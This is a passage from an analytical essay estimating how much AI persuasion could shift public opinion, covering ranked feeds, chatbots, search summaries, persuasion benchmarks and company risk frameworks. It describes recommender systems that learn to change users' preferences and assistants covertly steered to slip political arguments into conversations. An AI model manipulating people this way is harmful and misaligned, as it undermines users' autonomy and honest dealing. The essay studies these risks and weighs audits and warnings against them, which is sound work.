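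The consumption data in earlier sections fit this argument well. Political extremism on YouTube and the Russian accounts on Twitter both had small, committed audiences. The claim about quality also has some support. Although AI made propaganda cheaper to produce, it did not make it more convincing in an experiment with 8,221 people summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Propaganda written by AI moved opinions by 21 percentage points, and real covert propaganda moved them by 23.

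The same review provides the most relevant evidence on what has reached feeds. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, and AI companies' own investigations of influence operations have found little evidence that people widely shared the material. A rough calculation shows how small this could be for one person. In Meta's 2020 experiments, untrustworthy sources supplied 2.6% of participants' ranked Facebook feeds, and the control group in one of them saw 267 posts a day. If everything from those sources was misleading and AI made 1% of it, a participant would see:

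267 × 0.026 × 0.01 = 0.07 posts a day, or about one every two weeks

The 1% figure could be far too low, because people can't always recognise AI-generated content. If they missed nine cases in ten, the true share would be 10%, and the participant would see about two such posts every three days. The figure also covers only flagged content, so it excludes misleading posts that nobody flagged and AI-made videos that are merely entertaining, which may be much more common. Altman said in 2025 that people clearly like watching other people's AI-generated videos. A feed could therefore contain a lot of AI-generated material, very little of it intended to persuade.

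The argument about demand is weaker for ranked feeds than for websites that people have to visit. Suppose a system chooses from 1,000 videos that might suit Mara, 20 of them misleading, and someone adds 1,000 misleading AI-made videos. If the system predicts that she will swipe past the new ones, her feed hardly changes. But if they appeal to her as much as the others, misleading videos now make up 51% of the pool and could take up about half her feed, although she never looked for them. Her dislike of misleading videos protects her only if it shows in her behaviour, and she may not realise which videos are misleading.

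The sceptics are probably right about crude propaganda, and the low share of AI-generated material supports them so far. Their argument is much less reassuring about false content that is as entertaining as anything else in the feed. It also doesn't apply to assistants, whose users have already chosen to listen.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds strong evidence of persuasion by AI in laboratories, but little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or effective outside them. Besides the cost of distribution, it gives two reasons why persuasion may be harder in real life: people have more to lose by being wrong, and they hear competing views. It concludes that the risk could level off, or could rise sharply as people come to depend on AI.

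One experiment it summarises shows how an AI tool might influence people without an advertisement or a conversation about politics. As 1,506 people wrote about social media, a biased model suggested text. Their beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% noticed the bias. Millions of people already use AI writing tools, but the researchers chose the subject in this experiment, and most of what people write at work leaves little room for suggestions that favour one side.

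### Recommenders that learn to change their users

Another forecast is that a recommendation system trained to maximise engagement over months might learn to change what its existing users like, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. This could happen even if nobody used the system for propaganda.

Suppose a *short-term* system shows Mara the cooking videos she prefers, and she watches for five minutes a day, or 50 minutes over ten days. A *long-term* system learns that people like her can acquire a taste for political arguments, so it shows her those instead. She watches for only two minutes a day for the first three days, then acquires the taste and watches for nine minutes a day for the next seven, a total of 69 minutes. Nobody programmed the system to change her interests, but changing them raised its score.

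Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, turned this idea into a mathematical model. It represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u*ₜ, and the item the user chooses as a matching list, *x*ₜ. Multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results gives the value the user gets from the item:

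engagement at time *t* = *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ

The system shows the user a set of items, the user picks one, and the set shown influences what the user will prefer next. A short-term system maximises engagement at the next step, while a long-term system, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), maximises total engagement over time and can increase it by changing the user's preferences.

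The researchers tested both on simulated users. They scored the chosen items by users' preferences at the time, by users' initial preferences, and by what the researchers call "natural" preferences, which users would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| System | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
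| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system got the most engagement, but users ended up choosing things that had no value by their original tastes. Judged by engagement alone, this would have looked like a success. The short-term system also shifted users' preferences, though less. The penalty largely prevented the shift, with a loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. Engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-term system, which a company would not consider slight, but only 8% lower than with the short-term one.

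The result depends on how the researchers designed the simulated users. They made people with certain tastes choose more predictably, so a system could gain by moving others towards those tastes. They also assumed, following a theory from economics, that people tend to adopt preferences they expect to be able to satisfy. The simulation therefore shows that a long-term system will shift users' preferences under these conditions, but not whether the conditions hold for real people. Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation of this kind occurs in practice.

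Parts of the forecast have support outside simulation. YouTube and Meta have published work on using reinforcement learning in recommendation, so the long-term systems are not hypothetical. Carroll and colleagues also cite experiments in which changing what people saw affected their moods, beliefs or preferences. In the X experiment, too, the ranked feed changed some opinions and whom people followed.

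The forecast is that systems will push people towards whatever makes them easier to engage, but influence alone doesn't confirm this. Testing it would require randomly assigning real users to short-term and long-term systems, measuring their tastes separately from their clicks, and checking whether the long-term group's tastes moved in the more profitable direction. None of the field experiments on Facebook, Instagram or X did this. On YouTube, the gap between what users and bots watched stayed about the same over 60 videos, which is some evidence against a fast shift towards partisan content. A slow shift could look like the pattern on TikTok, where recommendations became more individual over months, but a system that was only learning people's tastes would produce the same pattern.

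Of these forecasts, this one requires the least new exposure, because most of the time people spend on TikTok and Instagram is already in feeds that could do this. It is also the least specific about politics. A system that turned occasional viewers of football clips into devoted ones would confirm the theory even if it didn't affect any election.

### How companies treat the risk

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, tracked it alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. In April 2025, the company removed it from the tracked categories, which it limited to severe, measurable harms that would be sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

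Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

The two decisions conflict less than they appear to. Persuasion usually works slowly and through many people, so it fits poorly in a framework designed for sudden catastrophes. Much of the protection also has to come from monitoring how people use a model, because developers can't tell from a test before release who will use it to reach an audience. But rules on use protect only against misuse by customers, and do little if the company itself wants to persuade people or if anyone can download the model.

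In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a warning level for persuasion, with extra safety reviews and restrictions for any model that succeeds in more than 60% of attempts to persuade. The laboratory and its partner Concordia AI released version 2.0 of the underlying framework in July 2026, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

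### What a simulated voter can measure

The laboratory measured success in two ways. In the first, 8,913 people rated their agreement with statements such as "Disposable plastic products should be completely banned" from 1 to 10, discussed them with a model over more than five turns, and rated them again. The model tried to move them away from their initial view, and any movement in that direction counted as a success. In the second, another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, played the voter, starting from opinions like those of the human participants. These are six of the results:

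| Persuading model | Success with people | Success with the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

The simulated voter was much easier to persuade. Only Claude Sonnet 4 passed the 60% warning level with people, but eight of the ten models tested on the simulated voter did. The laboratory concluded that simulated voters can't directly replace people, but thought they might after a correction because the overall pattern was similar. Of the nine models tested both ways, GPT-4o came eighth with people and second with the simulated voter, so a simple correction would not be enough.

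Even the human scores are easy to overstate. About 15% of people moved opposite to the intended direction with Claude Sonnet 4, and about 28% did with Qwen 2.5 72B. Subtracting these from the success rates leaves net figures of about 48% and 13%. Moving from 1 to 2 on the scale also counts as a success, although the person still strongly disagrees.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the model-on-model tests with newer systems for an updated version of the report and found reasoning models considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. They also proposed a training method that reduced opinion shifts by up to 62%, apparently by making models harder to persuade. The method could protect AI agents that negotiate or make decisions for people, but it wouldn't make the people themselves harder to persuade.

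None of these scores measures reach, and making the voter more realistic would not change that. The test starts the conversation, delivers every message and doesn't let the voter close the app. It therefore fixes the chance of receiving a message, the first factor in Zaller's model, at 100% and measures only the chance of accepting it. Suppose one model succeeds in 90% of 1,000 conversations, while another succeeds in 45% of ten million. Only the first would trigger the warning, even though it persuades 900 people and the second persuades 4.5 million.

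The laboratory's method requires an analysis of the "deployment environment", but for persuasion this analysis described types of conversation, such as political campaigning or marketing, and didn't count who would take part. The laboratory acknowledged that a single short session can't test for mass manipulation and called for longer studies of real deployments. How many people a model reaches depends on the product as well as the model. In a separate test on ballot measures, QwQ-32b, a model that anyone can download, had the highest score, 97.2%. Its score would have been the same whether one person ran it at home or a messaging app offered it to a billion people.

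## Three forecasts recalculated with measured exposure

Combining estimates of how persuasive AI is with the measurements of exposure gives a rough idea of how many opinions would change. The equation takes Zaller's two steps, receiving and accepting, and adds a third factor for time:

change in population opinion = share of people reached × effect per person reached × fraction of the effect that lasts

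If a message reaches 10% of adults, raises support for a policy by 20 percentage points among them, and half of that effect remains when it matters, support in the whole population rises by 1 percentage point (0.10 × 20 × 0.5). The equation leaves out influence between people, such as a persuaded voter persuading a neighbour. It also treats the factors as independent, although the people who are hardest to reach may also be the hardest to persuade. It can still help identify which factor limits a particular actor's influence.

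### An outsider with a chatbot

A political campaign or a foreign government that runs its own chatbot has to recruit its listeners. When Chen and colleagues offered people $1 for a conversation, 0.88% of those who saw the advertisement held one. The researchers' round figures for the effect are 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later, so roughly 38% lasts:

0.0088 × 13 × (5 ÷ 13) = **0.044 percentage points**

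Among 130 million adults, about half the adult population of the United States, that is 57,000 changed opinions. Better persuasion and higher uptake would change the result as follows:

| Chatbot | Change in opinion | People out of 130 million |
|---|---|---|
| As measured | 0.044 points | 57,000 |
| Twice as persuasive | 0.088 points | 115,000 |
| Ten times the uptake | 0.44 points | 575,000 |
| Both | 0.88 points | 1.15 million |

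Doubling uptake would increase the chatbot's effect on the population exactly as much as doubling its persuasiveness, but uptake could grow far more. If half the listeners already agree with the chatbot, it can't move the group by more than 50 points, even if it permanently converts everyone else. At 0.88% uptake, even that 50-point shift would change the population's opinion by only 0.44 points. The existing chatbot would achieve the same change with ten times the audience. Forecasts of "superhuman persuasion" therefore imply little about people who aren't listening, unless they also include a reason to expect those people to start.

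A tenfold rise in uptake looks unlikely from invitations alone. Without the $1, 55 conversations came from 14,523 accounts, an uptake of 0.38%. When Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters to recruit for their assistant, 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in 1,000, even though the study paid them. Email is easy to ignore and the study asked for months of participation, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, both suggest that very few people will try an unfamiliar chatbot because a stranger invites them.

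An outsider can also buy ordinary advertising. Chen and colleagues cite YouTube's estimate that a month-long campaign would reach 42 million people. If a video keeps only 1% of its experimental effect, their most pessimistic assumption, the campaign would win 21,000 votes. If it keeps 14%, as their median expert expected, the campaign would win about 294,000, five times as many as the chatbot. The chatbot adds to the risk from outsiders only to the extent that it can outperform such advertising.

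An outsider might avoid recruitment by publishing material for popular assistants to repeat, as the "Pravda" network may already do. Velez and colleagues note that this could have larger effects than those they found in their experiment, which did not test this approach.

### The owner of a feed

The owner of a feed doesn't need to recruit anyone. If one adult in five used X, and switching on its ranking moved all of them by the 4.7 points measured in the 2023 experiment, the population would move by 0.94 points. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Social Media in 2026* (2026) puts X's share of adults lower, at 18%:

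0.18 × 4.7 = **0.85 percentage points**

Across the confidence interval for the 4.7 points, the result ranges from 0.13 to 1.6. The calculation assumes the whole effect lasts, which is reasonable only while people keep using the feed.

This is an illustration of what reach does to the result, and it would be a bad forecast. The 4.7 points apply only to the 24% of participants who began on the chronological feed. If ranking ever moved the rest, it did so before the experiment. Applying the effect only to users who still had ranking to switch on gives a much smaller number:

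0.18 × 0.24 × 4.7 = 0.20 percentage points

The 0.85 points are therefore better understood as an estimate of the difference between a country where every X user has a ranked feed and one where none does. Any such change has mostly happened already.

The outcomes also differ. The outsider's 5 points are the share of people who came to support a policy, but the policy-priorities score in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment isn't a head count. The published quartiles suggest that each person scored 0, one third, two thirds or 1, depending on how many of three priorities Republicans favour. A rise of 4.7 points would then mean that about one person in seven added one Republican priority. The result on the Trump investigations is closer to a head count and gives a similar population figure of 0.99 points at X's current reach, though neither outcome measures votes.

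Pew's 18% includes people who rarely open X, and their opinions would probably change less than those of the regular users in the experiment. But an owner who set the ranking to change opinions might have a larger effect than the experiment found, and nobody has shown that X did this with its 2023 ranking. The nearest tests are the experiments with re-ranked feeds, which moved feelings about the parties by only a few degrees on a 100-degree scale.

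The forecast also depends on reach, which varies widely between platforms. Facebook reaches 70% of adults, so a 4.7-point effect on its users would move the adult population by 3.3 points. No experiment has found such an effect on Facebook, but none has turned on its algorithmic ranking for people who had never had it.

### The provider of an assistant or a search engine

The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports that 49% of American adults use a chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, based on a Pew survey from February 2026. One company therefore reaches about nine out of ten chatbot users. About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026), so many users are occasional.

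In an eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues made the first measurement of how a steered assistant affects beliefs in everyday use. They estimated an effect of 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. This is the average for everyone who had the steered assistant, including the 40% who never saw it mention the policy, so it needs no further reduction for missed messages.

An assistant could also wait for users to bring up politics and then argue at length. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterm elections. Eight percent said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, and most of these had asked about candidates or issues. The calculation for this group uses the lasting effect of 5 points from Chen and colleagues:

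| What the provider does | Adults reached | Effect per person | Change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips in arguments, to daily users only | 25% | 1 point | 0.25 points |
| Slips in arguments, to all ChatGPT users | 44% | 1 point | 0.44 points |
| Argues openly with people who ask about the election | 8% | 5 points | 0.40 points |

Given the uncertainty in the 1-point estimate, the second row could be anywhere from −0.7 to 1.6 points. A negative value would mean the arguments backfired, which the more precise attitude index in the same experiment makes unlikely, so a reasonable range for an assistant is zero to about 1.6 points.

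Some of the assumptions raise the estimate. Participants in the stealth experiment were paid to use the assistant often, and the subject was one on which opinions should be easy to change. The 8% use several companies' chatbots, and people who ask about politics tend to be the most engaged, which usually makes them the hardest to persuade. On the other hand, a company could steer its assistant more forcefully than the researchers did.

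Search summaries have the largest audience of all. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77% of adults come across them at least sometimes. When Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* asked about reading them, 60% said they did. Their effect on beliefs in ordinary use remains unmeasured. Xu and colleagues found that slanted summaries on mock search pages moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If everyone who reads summaries searched for the same disputed issue and saw a slanted answer, the population would move by:

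0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 SD

That is the upper limit for a single search, assuming the effect doesn't fade. If only a tenth of these readers looked up the issue, the figure would be 0.015 SD. In the basic-income experiment, a shift of 0.36 SD corresponded to 21 percentage points of support. On that very rough conversion, 0.015 SD is about 0.9 points and 0.15 SD is about 9. Search summaries could therefore shift support by anywhere from zero to about 9 points, but the upper end would require the public to suddenly search for one subject, as it might during an epidemic or a war.

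### Whether a high baseline makes AI matter less

Software already selects most of what Americans watch on TikTok and Instagram. One conclusion is that AI will add little persuasion risk. People have lived with machine selection for years, and its measured political effects are small. A feed has a fixed number of places, so an AI-written post has to displace one that already held attention well. Better prediction will presumably bring some gains, but X already ranks posts with the type of neural network behind modern chatbots, and the public has not become easy to influence.

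The same baseline can support a more worrying conclusion, because platforms have already built an audience, which is the hard part of persuasion. Whoever controls the ranking can change what it optimizes for without having to persuade anyone to install, click or reply. The small effects measured so far come mostly from systems that rank for engagement, so they are weak evidence about the effects of systems tuned to change opinions.

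The calculations support the second conclusion, at least for comparing actors. The feed owner's effect of 0.85 points is 19 times the outsider's 0.044. The gap comes from reach, which is 18% for the owner and 0.88% for the outsider, since the effects per person are similar, at 4.7 and 5 points. An outsider with a much more persuasive chatbot would still be far behind an owner with an ordinary feed. Even the more cautious figure of 0.20 points for the feed is more than four times the outsider's.

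However, this doesn't establish that an owner could move opinions by much more than a point. That would require evidence that deliberate steering works considerably better than ranking for engagement. The re-ranking experiments don't provide it, because they measured feelings about the parties and mostly aimed to reduce division. An experiment that ranked a feed to promote one side of a policy question would be far more informative, but hard to justify ethically.

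More capable AI makes steering easier and more precise for an owner, even if each message persuades no better than before. Language models can sort posts by meaning, as they did for Stray and colleagues, so an owner with other aims could use them to promote a particular argument no matter who made it or where it appeared.

People's baseline exposure to politics is also much lower than their baseline time on the feed. The median American phone showed about 21 seconds of election terms a day during the 2024 campaign. A platform's owner could show people several times as much without filling much of the feed. It is uncertain whether people would read the extra posts or swipe past them, and some users probably see little politics because they want little.

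### Competing messages and repeated ones

In an election, both sides send messages. If two campaigns run equally good chatbots with equal audiences, the net effect in the equation is zero, however persuasive the technology becomes:

net change = (reach × effect × fraction lasting) for one side − the same product for the other

Competition protects the public less when the persuader owns the channel. A rival campaign can buy advertisements on X, but it can't re-rank the feed or rewrite an assistant's answers. It has to reply through other channels, which many of the same people also use. This protection depends on several large companies having different aims, and it is weaker for chatbots than for social media because so many chatbot users use ChatGPT.

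Repetition could make up for fading. If each conversation adds the same effect, and a fixed fraction remains by the time of the next one, the total approaches a limit:

limit = effect of one conversation ÷ (1 − fraction remaining)

With the outsider's figures and one conversation a month, the limit is 13 ÷ (1 − 0.38), or about 21 points. This is a useful but modest gain of 60% over a single conversation. If 38% of the effect remains after a month, about 80% should remain after a week, so weekly conversations would raise the limit to 65 points. That is impossible if half the listeners agreed from the start, so later conversations must persuade less than earlier ones.

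The experiments suggest that additional exposure soon adds less persuasion. Hearing more of the stealth assistant's arguments did not persuade people further, and months of re-ranked feeds changed affective polarization by less than 0.03 standard deviations. On X, newly followed accounts may have kept repeating the message.

Timing may matter more than the number of repetitions. Velez and colleagues found a stealth effect of 0.099 SD among the 24% of final respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income within the last 24 hours, compared with 0.059 SD for openings within the last week and 0.034 SD for everyone. The comparison isn't a true experiment, because people who discussed money that day may differ from the rest. But the pattern is consistent with the effect of short arguments fading within days, and it suggests that an assistant would have the most influence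 just before a vote.

### Close elections

Each switched vote changes the margin by two votes, so the outsider's 0.044 points would change it by 0.09 points, too little to reverse even Australia's 2010 election, which was decided by 0.24%. If every changed opinion became a changed vote, the 0.44 points for an assistant used by 44% of adults would change the margin by 0.88 points, nearly four times what was needed to reverse that election.

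Most people whose opinions changed would not change their votes, because they weigh many issues when they vote. A voter whom a chatbot persuades about college fees may still support the same party. If one in ten changed opinions led to a changed vote, the assistant would move the margin by 0.09 points.

Small effects matter more when an operator can concentrate them. In a district with 500,000 adults, the outsider's chatbot would hold about 4,400 conversations and change 220 opinions. Contests decided by fewer than 220 votes are rare, and the campaign would have to know in advance where one would occur. A feed's owner could change the ranking in every close district at almost no extra cost.

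Almost anything can decide a nearly tied election, including the weather or a late advertisement, so an effect that could reverse an election isn't necessarily large. The possibility of a reversal is a better reason to care who controls the channel, because whoever controls it may use it to help the candidate they prefer.

These effects would not be visible in polls. Pew's survey of social media use questioned 5,511 adults and has a margin of error of 1.8 points, larger than any of the central estimates for a feed or an assistant. A half-point shift would be indistinguishable from sampling error, and even a visible shift could have many causes. Researchers could attribute a shift to the feed or assistant only by comparing randomly assigned groups.

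### Whether anyone would notice, and leave

Users are good at noticing that a chatbot is arguing with them, but much worse at noticing that it has changed their minds. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment with AI summaries and user reviews, participants mostly said they were sceptical of the summaries and ranked them as less influential than the reviews. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them first, and they often influenced people who had marked them as unhelpful.

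General scepticism is therefore a poor safeguard, and it is already common. Among Americans who ever get news from chatbots, 57% say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Labels don't seem to help much either. Chen and colleagues found that chatbots were equally persuasive whether they presented themselves as human or as AI. A specific warning may work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), a short warning before the conversation made people harder to persuade.

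Outside audits are more promising than users' own vigilance, and Velez and colleagues recommend them for assistants. They would work less well on feeds because every user sees something different, so an audit needs many accounts. Audits could also miss an assistant that slants its answers only for certain users, such as those in a swing state.

Discovery would limit persuasion only if people then left, and they can be slow to leave. The share of American adults who use X fell from 23% in 2021 to 18% in 2026, a period in which the platform changed its owner and name and faced years of argument about its politics. Pew Research Center's survey can't show why people left. If they all left because of the politics, that cut the owner's reach by about a fifth over five years. Republicans and Democrats now use X at about the same rate, 20% and 19%.

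The incentives for an assistant are harder to judge because the stealth experiment paid people to keep using theirs. Velez and colleagues used an AI model trained on human preferences to score replies to the same opening messages. The stealth replies scored 0.41 SD higher than replies written to persuade openly, which suggests that open persuasion would make a product less appealing.

A company that cared only about revenue would presumably avoid that, but one that badly wanted to win a particular vote might not. An open conversation about basic income moved people by 21 points. If 40% of that lasted, each user reached would move by 8.4 points, compared with 1 point for the stealth assistant. The company could lose 88% of its users and still change as many opinions as it would by keeping all of them and persuading quietly. The comparison overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because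 the researchers paid people to have those conversations. Even so, losing users might damage the business long before it prevented the persuasion.

### What should change a forecast

Higher scores on persuasion tests deserve less weight than they usually get, because they affect only one factor, and for an outsider that factor is not the main constraint. More AI-written posts shouldn't raise a forecast unless more people see them. Growth in the number of chatbot users shouldn't raise it either, because most of their conversations have nothing to do with politics. The share of U.S. adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*.

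These observations should raise a forecast:

- **More people ask assistants about politics.** The share who used chatbots for election information was 8% in October 2026. If it reached 24% before the next presidential election, the estimate for open persuasion would triple from 0.40 to 1.2 points.
- **Chatbots become a habitual source of news.** Only 3% of adults often get news from them, according to Haner. Growth in that group would matter more than growth in the total.
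- **A steered assistant has a larger effect on its real users.** A lasting shift of 0.1 SD, about three times the first estimate, would be strong evidence if the participants were unpaid and the subject were one they already had views about.
- **Search summaries change beliefs outside the laboratory.** A browser extension can already remove summaries from real searches. Adding questions about the subjects people looked up would fill the largest gap in these calculations.
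- **People trust AI more.** Xu and colleagues found that slanted summaries generally had larger effects on people with more trust in AI, so rising trust would increase the effect per person even if the summaries stayed the same.
- **Switching on another platform's ranking changes opinions too.** The X result comes from one platform, one summer and 1,206 people. The same result on Instagram or TikTok would apply to two or three times as many adults.
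- **An audit catches a provider slanting its answers, and few users leave.** This would show both that a company was willing to do it and that the market did not punish it.

These should lower one:

- **A repeat of the X experiment finds nothing.** The estimate for feed owners would then rest mainly on the re-ranking experiments, which changed party feelings and did not test policy opinions.
- **Effects disappear within days in everyday use.** An operator would then have to reach people again just before each vote, which gives auditors a known period to watch.
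- **Warnings keep working.** If a short notice still reduces persuasion after people have seen it hundreds of times, assistants could carry one at little cost.
- **Users spread across more providers.** If ChatGPT's share of adults fell from 44% to 15% and no rival replaced it, the most that one company could do by slipping in arguments would fall by two thirds.
- **Regular independent audits find no unexplained changes in political answers.** This would be most reassuring if the auditors tested accounts with different locations and histories, since a provider could otherwise target the users they had not imitated.
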